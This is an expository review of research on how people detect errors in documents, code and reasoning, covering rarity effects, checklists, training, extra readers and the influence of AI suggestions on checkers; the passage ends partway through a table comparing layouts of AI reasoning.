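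Errors in reasoning are often delocalized, meaning that a reader has to connect separate lines to find them. To find the hidden division by zero, for example, a reader had to connect line 9 of the solution with line 3, and this would be harder if the division came on line 90. Later steps in a long argument also have more earlier lines they might contradict. Comparing every line with every earlier one takes 45 comparisons in a ten-line solution and 4,950 in a hundred-line one. Nobody reads like that, so people have to rely on noticing which earlier lines matter.

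### Why people miss things that are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated baggage screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. The finding is experimental, since the researchers set how common targets were, and others have reproduced it many times. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

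People may miss more targets when targets are rare because they become less willing to report one, rather than worse at recognising them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches where targets were rare and searches where they were present about half of the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity (how well they could recognise targets) did not change significantly. The average shift in criterion may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only their more striking results.

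According to a leading account of the effect, people also give up their search sooner when targets are rare. Their minds may wander too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. It is hard to tell such lapses from a higher criterion by looking at the responses alone, because someone who isn't paying attention and answers "nothing there" by default will also make fewer detections and fewer false alarms.

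Raising the criterion can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose the checker from the example of 100 solutions, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, reads 1,000 solutions, of which only 20 are wrong. She will flag 12 wrong solutions and 98 right ones, so about nine in ten of her flags will be mistaken. If she keeps the same sensitivity but raises her criterion from about 0.5 to 1, she will flag 8 wrong solutions and 38 right ones. She avoids 60 false alarms but misses four more errors, which is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could in a bridge design or a drug dose.

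Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. People who check documents seldom get such quick feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them.

The effect of rarity might even reverse. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items into categories without feedback, and as one category became rarer, they included more borderline cases in it. A proofreader who has found no real mistakes for 50 pages might likewise start objecting to harmless phrases.

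The experiments in the meta-analysis used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and single letters, so applying the effect to text or code is an inference that calls for caution. Someone searching a suitcase for a knife knows roughly what it looks like, but an error in reasoning can take almost any form. The inference is still plausible, since a reader also has to decide how suspicious a passage must be before they object and how long to keep looking.

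Researchers have had trouble eliminating people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people respond more slowly. The only attempt that increased detection interrupted the search with short bursts of frequent targets and gave feedback during the bursts, but it also increased false alarms. A related method adds images with known targets, called catch trials, to keep people alert. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, sensitivity was no higher with catch trials than with having every image checked twice.

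### What this means for long, mostly correct documents

In a long document with a single error, the error may be near the end or contradict something many pages earlier, and the reader may have stopped expecting to find one. These effects shouldn't be multiplied together, because they overlap and were measured on different tasks. But a detection rate from a short text full of errors is probably too high for such a document. The same caution applies to experiments on AI reasoning in which most of the solutions were wrong, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues.

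Careful reading is also slow. At 200 lines per hour, 10,000 lines of code would take 50 hours. Someone with one afternoon would have to read more than ten times as fast or choose which parts to read. The position experiment suggests that alphabetical order shouldn't determine that choice. Fregnan and colleagues propose that reviewing tools show the most problematic files first, or that authors tell reviewers where to start. Several people checking the same document could also start in different places, so that the last pages don't always get the least attention.

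False alarms become a bigger problem as a document gets longer. Suppose a checker reads correct solutions of 500 steps each and has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each step, independently of the others. If she rejects every solution in which she objects to a step, she will reject more than 99% of them. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, she would reject 39%.

Raising her criterion further would make her miss most real errors. With a d′ of 1.5 for each step, she would detect only about 6% of errors at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A better approach is to mark suspicious steps on the first reading and examine them more closely afterwards, much as radiologists learned to do with X-rays. At a false alarm rate of 10%, she would have about 50 correct steps to recheck, and would still have missed 40% of the errors on the first reading.

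## Do checklists, training and extra readers raise detection?

Organisations that want checkers to find more errors usually give them a checklist, train them, or have several people read the same document. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on software documents and medical papers. Extra readers help most reliably, though by less than simple probability suggests. A checklist on its own has made little difference in most experiments, and short training has had a small effect.

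### What a checklist asks of a reader

A generic checklist is a set of questions that every reader applies to the whole document. For example, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, gave programmers a page of 27 questions about code, such as whether it uses all constants correctly. They describe four weaknesses of such lists:

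- The questions usually come from past errors, so readers may overlook new kinds.
- There are often too many questions, with little advice on how to answer them.
- Readers don't have to write down how they reached an answer, so nobody can check their work.
- Every reader has to look for everything, and may get lost in detail.

Two other methods are meant to avoid these problems. In scenario-based reading, each reader looks for one class of fault and follows a procedure for finding it. One member of a team might look for inconsistent data types and another for missing functions. In perspective-based reading, each reader takes the role of someone who will need the document, such as a tester, designer or user, and produces something from it. A reader acting as a tester writes test cases, works out by hand what the code would do with each, and compares the results with the specification.

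### Where the experiments disagree

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested scenario-based reading on 48 graduate students. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent. Participants worked in teams of three on specifications for a water level monitor and a car's cruise control, which had 42 and 26 known faults, all natural errors. They read alone for up to two hours and then met to agree on a list. The "ad hoc" teams had only a description of the types of fault. The table shows the average share of faults on the teams' final lists.

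| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Teams using scenarios found the most faults in every column. The checklist didn't help the students, and the professionals who used it did significantly worse than those who read ad hoc. But there were only six professional teams, so each of their percentages is an average of two inspections. The students may have scored higher than the professionals because they were taking a course in formal methods and the specifications were mostly in a formal notation.

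The scenarios gave each reader a procedure and also divided the work so that the three readers looked for different faults. Either change could have raised the team's total. Concentrating on one class of fault doesn't seem to have stopped readers from finding others. The scenarios covered fewer than half of the known faults, yet the student teams using them found 51% on average, so they must have found some faults that no scenario covered.

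*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) also found no evidence that a checklist significantly improved inspections, based on an analysis of 308 inspections by professional engineers.

The results for perspective-based reading are less consistent. Laitenberger and colleagues compared it with their checklist in three rounds of a training course for 60 developers at Bosch Telecom. The developers inspected modules of the company's own software, each with 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 defects, most of them planted. Everyone used the checklist on one module and a perspective on another, with no time limit, and half started with the perspective. Pairs of readers found more defects with perspectives than with the checklist, and spent less time per defect. As with Porter and Votta's scenarios, this may be partly because each pair divided the work. One member read as a tester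 and the other as a code analyst, whereas with the checklist both answered the same questions.

Other experiments with related methods showed no benefit. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two in which students using scenarios like Porter's did no better, possibly because they had too much to learn at once. In another, students whose scenarios followed a system's inputs, outputs and files found fewer defects than students who read ad hoc.

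Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective based reading*, combined the available experiments and found that perspective-based reading had no clear benefit for teams. On requirements documents, it did better than ad hoc reading but worse than checklists. This is hard to reconcile with Porter and Votta's finding that checklists were no better than ad hoc reading, but checklists vary a great deal, and a good one may work much better than a poor one. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, which is a reason for caution about experiments run by people who helped develop the method they tested.

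### Why producing something may matter more than a list

A reader can answer "yes" to "Are all constants used correctly?" after a glance at the page, but has to work out what the code does to write a test case and predict its result. Written test cases also help show whether the reader followed the method, which ticks on a checklist don't. Laitenberger and colleagues could confirm that their developers had followed it by looking at the notes and test cases they handed in.

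Basili and Selby's results fit this explanation. The professionals they studied found the most faults when they had to write out what each part of a program did, as the code analysts at Bosch also had to. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of writing something down. An experiment that did would divide the work the same way for two groups and ask only one of them to write. Until someone runs it, Ciolkowski's mixed results are a reason not to assume the effect is large.

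The same distinction applies to written arguments. If a checklist includes the question "Is every claim justified?", a reader who finds the false claim in the flawed proof about primes plausible will answer yes. If she instead has to test each claim on the first three numbers it applies to, she will find the error. But such an instruction has to suit the argument, and whoever writes it needs some idea of where the argument might fail.

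### Checklists for what a paper should report

Checklists are more clearly useful when everyone knows in advance what a document should contain. Medical journals use one called CONSORT, which lists what a report of a randomised trial should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool based on the CONSORT checklist, with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report. After a training module, each used the tool on one manuscript, with instructions to take no more than 30 minutes. The tool broke eight parts of the checklist into specific pieces of information, and users had to say whether each was there. For a ninth part, they checked whether the trial's main outcome matched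 the one its authors had registered.

The comparison was with comments by the journals' own reviewers on the same 119 manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers provided the answer key.

| | Junior researchers with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Completely reported items flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
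| Unswitched outcomes flagged | 23% | 2% |

On average, the junior researchers classified 6.4 of the nine parts correctly, compared with 5.0 for usual peer review. The journals' reviewers criticised complete items about as often as incomplete ones, so their d′ was roughly zero, while the junior researchers' was about 1.4. Experienced reviewers may still be able to recognise an incomplete report. Chauvin and colleagues counted an item as accepted if the reviewer didn't comment on it, and many reviewers probably never checked.

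The tool also produced many false alarms, at least partly because it marked an item as incomplete if any information was missing. The researchers who wrote the answer key did so only if the gap would seriously hinder someone reviewing the evidence.

These results are about missing information, which is much easier to list in advance than faulty reasoning. Every trial report should say how the researchers generated the random sequence, so a tool can include that item before anyone has seen the paper, but it can't list a false step that only one paper contains. A report could also describe a biased method of randomisation in full and pass the check. Still, the tool helps with omissions, because readers don't have to work out for themselves what the report should contain.

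Reminding reviewers about such a list seems to do much less. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) combines two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, that emailed some reviewers reminders to check the items on reporting checklists. The share of items that the papers reported adequately was only two percentage points higher with the emails, a difference that could easily be chance. COBPeer's users may have done so much better because they had to answer every question, but they also had training and no other task. The studies also measured different things. Chauvin and colleagues measured what reviewers flagged, while the email trials measured how complete the papers were, and authors may have ignored what the reviewers told them.

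### How much does training help?

In the largest experiment on training, a BMJ trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers assessed three papers, each with nine major planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on assessing trials, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third paper about six months later.

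| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Home study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found almost one more error, on average, than untrained reviewers. On the third, the difference shrank to about half an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and for making several comparisons.

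The gap narrowed because the untrained group's score rose more between the two papers, not because the trained reviewers got worse. Cochrane's review reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures appear to come from the third paper, with both trained groups combined. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.20 to 0.90, so some of the benefit may well have lasted, but the trained reviewers still missed almost two thirds of the errors.

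Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper. 92% of the home study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. The study had no sound paper for comparison, so it is unclear whether trained reviewers had become better judges or just stricter ones. About four in five of the reviewers who answered the question thought the training would improve their reviews. But on a five-point scale of review quality, the better of the two trained groups scored only 0.29 points above the untrained group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

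Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the BMJ trial with smaller ones and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. Results varied widely between trials, and quality ratings aren't the same as counts of errors found. Cochrane reached a similar conclusion in a later review but had little confidence in most of the evidence.

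A one-day workshop may be too short. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. That evidence is correlational, and people who choose such training may differ in other ways. But it fits with another finding by Bruce and colleagues. In two trials at a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician as an extra reviewer improved the quality of the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Adding someone who already had the expertise helped more than a day of reviewer training did at other journals. However, the two trials covered only 105 papers, and the same team ran both.

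### What extra readers should add, and what they do add

If a reader has probability *p* of finding an error, she misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* readers work independently, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Working alone, Panko's students found 63% of the spreadsheet errors, so the formula predicts 86% for two readers and 95% for three. His groups of three found 83%, so they missed 17% of the errors, more than three times the predicted 5%.

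The formula goes wrong because it treats every error as equally hard to find. Suppose a spreadsheet has eight errors, and any one reader has an 80% chance of finding each of the six easy ones and a 13% chance of finding each of the two hard ones. One reader finds 63% of the errors on average, as Panko's students did. Three independent readers find 99% of the easy errors but only 34% of the hard ones, which makes 83% overall. These numbers are invented to match the averages, but they show that differences in difficulty are enough to explain the gap, even if the students didn't influence one another.

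Differences in difficulty between errors always make the formula too optimistic, because extra readers spend much of their effort finding easy errors again. In the example, it would take 22 readers to have a 95% chance of finding a given hard error. If errors are equally difficult and groups form at random, the formula still gives the right average, even when some readers are much better than others.

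Pairs came closer to the prediction in Hatton's data. Individual engineers found 53% of the faults on average, so two independent readers should find 78%. His two-person teams found 76%. Hatton's faults may have varied less in difficulty than Panko's, and any shared blind spots matter less with two readers than with three.

Extra readers also add false alarms. In the example of 100 solutions, 20 of them wrong, three independent readers like the checker could reject a solution if any one of them flags it, or only if at least two do.

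| | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Three readers, any one can reject | 94% | 27% | 2% |
| Three readers, two must agree | 65% | 3% | 8% |

Letting any single reader reject a solution cuts the residual error rate to a fifth, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the correct solutions. Requiring two readers to agree on a rejection mostly reduces false alarms. Letting one reader reject makes sense when a wrong solution would do serious harm and someone can re-examine the rejected ones. Both results assume that readers judge independently and that all solutions are equally hard to judge, so real groups would do worse, especially if some wrong solutions look right to almost everyone.

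A group of readers should catch more errors if its members tend to miss different ones than if they share the same background and instructions. That may be why the statistician helped, and it is the reasoning behind giving each reader a separate scenario or perspective. Even then, every reader can miss the same error, as when all the AI systems in Litvak's test missed certain omissions.

### Do readers need to meet?

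Fagan designed his inspections around a meeting, on the theory that a group would find defects its members had missed on their own. In Panko's experiment, the groups never found a new error when they met, and one group left out an error that a member had reported.

Porter and Votta measured the same gains and losses. A gain is a fault that someone first notices at the meeting, and a loss is one that a reader finds alone but the team leaves off its final list.

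| Share of all known faults | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Gained at the meeting | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Lost at the meeting | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Net change | −3.3% | −1.7% |

So a team would have done at least as well by combining its members' lists without talking. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may persuade a reader that a real fault isn't one, or that readers forget why they objected. They suspect losses are larger in practice, because their teams met within a day or two of reading and companies often wait a week or more to meet. Laitenberger and colleagues found few gains or losses in their pairs.

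An overview in Communications of the ACM calls inspection meetings "of dubious value", but it also reports that Porter and colleagues, in their work at Lucent, found inspections with a meeting to be 30% better than those without one. These findings may differ because people use the time before the meeting differently. If they read only to become familiar with the document, as in Fagan's method, they do most of the searching at the meeting and find most of the errors there. People who have already searched thoroughly have fewer errors left to find when they meet.

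Meetings also take time that people could spend reading, so a fair test would compare a meeting with a second round of individual reading. Slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe such an experiment, with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. On a University of Maryland web page summarising his research on the question, Porter says that teams may be no more effective at analysing a document than individuals working alone.

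A meeting can still be worth holding to weed out false alarms, since most of the issues that Porter and colleagues' reviewers noted while reading alone were not real defects. But whoever sorts the issues should start from the combined list, with every reader's reasons in writing, so that a correct objection isn't lost because the reader who raised it forgot it or gave way. Readers should also finish their own lists before they see anyone else's, including an AI system's, because the benefit of an extra reader depends on her noticing things the others did not.

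## How far do prior opinions and AI suggestions steer a checker?

People often know something about a text before they check it, such as who wrote it, what it concludes or what another reader thought of it. Anchoring occurs when an opinion or suggestion seen first pulls a later judgment towards it. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. Either could make a checker miss errors she would have found alone, but a suggestion can also help her find errors she would have overlooked.

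### A paper's result and its author's name

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested for positive-outcome bias, the tendency of peer reviewers to be less critical of a paper that reports a positive result. They wrote two versions of a fictitious clinical trial report with planted errors, which differed only in whether the trial found a difference between treatments. According to EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version. The reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both.

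The bias also affected reviewers' verdicts. Overall, 97% recommended publishing the positive version and 80% recommended publishing the no-difference version. Most of the gap came from one journal, where only 71% recommended the no-difference version, as reported in Science News' *Journal bias*. At the other journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A reader who learns that a treatment made no difference may search the methods for what went wrong. She may also just be more inclined to object. Without a false alarm rate, we cannot tell how much of the extra detection came from that inclination.

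An author's reputation seems to affect whether reviewers accept a paper more than how many errors they find. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) describes an experiment in which Kanu Okike and colleagues sent reviewers a fake paper with five subtle errors. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of reviewers who could see the prestigious authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who couldn't. Both groups found about the same number of errors, so reviewers who saw the names were apparently more forgiving of the errors they noticed. But only 119 reviewers took part, too few to rule out a small effect on detection.

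In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed fixes to a Java program. They distributed their attention differently depending on whether they thought a senior or a junior developer had written the code, but their performance didn't differ significantly.

In mathematics, a famous name makes some arguments more persuasive. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0% to 100%, with the author's name shown or hidden at random. An informal argument about the digits of π scored 8 points higher when readers knew that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had written it. The researchers rated an argument based on a picture 17 points higher when they saw J. E. Littlewood's name. His name did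 not raise the students' ratings, perhaps because many had learned that a picture is not a proof.

Naming a textbook as the source of a formal proof did not make the proof more convincing to mathematicians. The textbook might have lacked authority, so Inglis and Mejia-Ramos gave 71 other mathematicians a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. Naming him made no difference either. They concluded that an author's name affects readers' judgment only if they are still uncertain after reading the argument.

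These experiments measured persuasion, not whether anyone missed an error. But readers of a long proof are usually left more uncertain, so the author's name can influence them more. The referees in Greiffenhagen's interviews sometimes checked less carefully when they trusted the author, and they may have been relying on reputation to resolve that uncertainty.

### Does another reviewer's comment narrow the search?

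Code review tools usually show reviewers their colleagues' earlier comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether seeing such a comment makes people overlook other kinds of bug. Each of the 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes, and about half saw a comment pointing out a bug. The researchers recorded whether each developer found another bug of the same kind and one of a different kind.

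| Bug to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: missing check for an empty value, the kind in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: a different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: corner case, the kind in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: a different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

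Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Developers rarely check whether a function has received an empty value, because they assume the calling code has already checked. The comment about empty values reminded them to do it. They already knew to look for corner cases, so a comment about one helped less, if at all.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that they don't distract is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of reviewers who saw a comment found the bug of a different kind, compared with 71% of those who didn't. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate loss. Even so, the first comment clearly did more good than harm.

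### What happens when reviewers start from an AI's list?

An AI system can give a reviewer a list of comments before she has read any code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of short programs with planted issues. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT-4), and others from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. Developers could delete, change or add comments.

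| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. Their own reviews became longer but contained no more of the planted issues, and the developers didn't save time or feel more confident.

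ChatGPT had listed 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added very few. If people find 50% of issues and an AI independently finds 42%, together they should find 71%. Part of the shortfall may be because some issues were hard for both. But the developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on fewer parts of the code, which suggests they searched less widely.

Tufano and colleagues say that ChatGPT helped with low-severity issues but not high-severity ones, although the two groups differed less in severity than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 3, two other developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and the additional issues that ChatGPT raised 1.6. Most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong.

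A stronger model would give reviewers a better list, though probably still an incomplete one. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, a system based on GPT-5.2 detected 46% of high-severity defects. Newer models may detect more. But the test measured the AI alone, so it doesn't show how a better list would affect people, who could find more defects with it or become less likely to look for the ones it omits.

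*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested during reviews, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. The agents' suggestions may have been worse. Effort could also matter, because a comment in Tufano and colleagues' experiment stayed in the review unless the developer deleted it, whereas someone has to decide to apply a code change.

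### When AI critiques help people find errors

Two experiments at OpenAI had more encouraging results. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts when they had critiques from a language model. The critiques also made people about 50% more likely to find the intended flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

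People who saw the model's critiques took most of the flaws they reported directly from them. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided people found, and added only about half that many of their own. They may have searched less, or the model may already have listed flaws they would have found.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, and other contractors reviewed it, typically for about 50 minutes. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers thought the main reason was that the reviewers wrote fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

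Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they improved the critique mainly by removing false alarms.

These results fit with Tufano and colleagues' if people who start from an AI's list usually end up with a detection rate close to the AI's. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, so its list helped them. ChatGPT was no better than the developers in the later experiment, so its list didn't help. The complete list raised detection to nearly 100% for the same reason. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different tasks. If it is right, starting from an AI's list helps a checker only when the AI is better than she is at finding errors.

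*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people answer exam questions, criticise an AI's answers, or judge the AI's criticism of those answers. In one mathematics test, the AI got 46% of its answers right. People who criticised its answers reached 53% accuracy, and people who judged its criticism reached 56%. The three-point gain is small, and the AI was a weak model. People's confidence also rose at each stage, in at least some cases faster than such modest gains would justify. With a stronger model, average confidence on mathematics rose from 2.19 to 3.63.

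AI critiques also raise false alarms, although newer models seem to produce fewer of them. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an experiment in which language models had to judge short programs, explain any problem and fix it. The original models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs marked as correct, and Farrag's newer ones rejected 20.3%. But some of those programs were faulty and had been marked as correct only because the tests behind the answer key had never run properly. With corrected labels, the newer models' false alarm rate was 5.9%, or 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. A checker who dismisses an AI's objection because the work is marked as correct may therefore be dismissing a real error.

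### Who accepts a wrong suggestion?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied 2,784 people checking figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value for one figure, and judged whether that value was correct. The researchers chose the values but presented them as extracted by an AI. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

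Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They also made the opposite mistake with one table, where only 21% accepted a correct value that took specialist knowledge to verify.

The experiment randomly varied three conditions:

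- Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong values but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers' statistical model showed no clear difference.
- The first three values were either all right or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus didn't improve accuracy.

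Beck and colleagues describe the first result as people avoiding effort. In signal detection terms, extra work raised people's criterion for objecting but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Asking checkers to correct every error they report could therefore let more errors through.

Attitudes towards AI made more difference. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. This finding is correlational. Also, more than half of the scored values were wrong, so people who objected more readily could have been more accurate without having better judgment.

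The experiment had no group that extracted the values without suggestions. It shows which errors people accept from a supposed AI, but not how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason not to generalise from paid volunteers. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in the outcome.

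People may even pay extra attention to work they believe an AI produced. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool. Other participants saw the same parts without the label.

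Practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line section. But the length of their eye movements hardly changed, which suggests that they didn't scan the code in finer detail. Many said they had been more thorough with the labelled code, while 20 of the 32 said their approach hadn't changed.

Participants may have spent the extra time for reasons other than distrust. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, some by comparing it with the code line by line. The software also highlighted the labelled parts. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra attention improved detection.

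### Does it help to judge first?

One remedy for anchoring is to have the checker read the text and record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. Tufano and colleagues propose this for code review, but they didn't test it.

An experiment in pathology suggests that judging first doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to the AI's. But they moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made them more accurate or less, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. Judging first may still have reduced the AI's influence, but measuring that would require a comparison with experts who saw its estimate from the start.

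The remedy may work better for lists of errors than for numerical estimates. A pathologist has to settle on one estimate, so giving weight to the AI's means giving less to her own. A code reviewer can keep her own list and add any errors she missed that the AI found. If she finds 50% of the errors and the AI finds 42%, the combined list could include as much as 71% of them, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones.

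The AI's list may well contain issues that human reviewers missed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 sets of code changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues the human reviewers had raised, but about 40% of its additional issues were meaningful. A reviewer who read ChatGPT's list afterwards would therefore have found some useful new points among a larger number that weren't useful.

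Sorting through AI suggestions takes time whenever a reviewer does it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their comments. Reviews took longer, and engineers said they felt obliged to check the fixes as well as the original code. Meta then hid the fixes unless a reviewer chose to open them. Tufano and colleagues found that starting with an AI review saved no time either. A reviewer therefore loses little time by reading the code first, though going through the AI's list afterwards adds work.

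Judging first also leaves a record of doubts that a checker might otherwise lose after seeing an AI's answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, those with advice still declined only 7% of the time. In these experiments, unlike Beck and colleagues', money made people with AI advice more accurate, because they overrode the advice more often. A checker who has written "I can't follow step 6" before seeing an AI's verdict can ask someone else about that step, even if the verdict sounds convincing.

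A checker who judges first, before seeing the AI's list, could lose the benefit of reminders, which helped developers in a study by Spadini and colleagues find a bug that few others noticed. She can recover some of that benefit by searching again after reading the list. If the list includes a missing check for an empty value, she can look for others, including where the AI found nothing.

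## How does the layout of an AI's reasoning affect error detection?

An AI system can present a solution as paragraphs, a numbered plan or a diagram. Developers can change the layout for every reader at once, which is easier than training checkers or finding more of them. Two experiments with students had seemingly opposite results. In one, students who read plain step-by-step text did worse than those who used any of three other layouts, but in the other, plain step-by-step text gave the best results of six formats.

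### Different displays of the same solution

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 125 students to one of four layouts. All four presented the same reasoning:

- Plain text: the steps appeared as ordinary paragraphs.
- Stepwise text: students saw one step at a time and used buttons to move back and forth.
- Program: each step was a line of simplified computer code.
- Graph: boxes held the quantities, and arrows showed which values each result came from.

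The three interactive layouts also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the solution, and gave each variable its own colour.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named correctly | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
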